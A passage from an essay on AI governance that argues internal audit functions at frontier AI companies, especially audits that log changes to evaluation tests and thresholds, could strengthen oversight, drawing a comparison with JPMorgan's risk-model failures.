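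Internal auditors could do part of the work without taking secrets out of the company. They are employees or contractors who check a company's controls and report directly to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the systems around it and of how the company makes decisions. Audits of a model are the most direct, but they need scarce specialists, hold up releases and go out of date quickly. The paper cites a pace of about one major release every 110 days, so a yearly audit would miss most new models. Audits of decision-making cost less and stay valid longer.

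An audit of decisions may also be the most useful kind when developers choose their own tests. An internal auditor with little knowledge of AI could record every change to a test or threshold, including who asked for it, when, and how it affected the score. A similar record at JPMorgan would have shown that the CIO pressed for a new model during a breach and that the bank left the limit unchanged.

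An obvious weakness of internal audit is that the company employs the auditors. JPMorgan's internal auditors rightly criticised the team that checked the CIO's marks but couldn't stop the bank from using the numbers. Internal auditors at an AI company would need the power to delay a release until the board had answered their findings.
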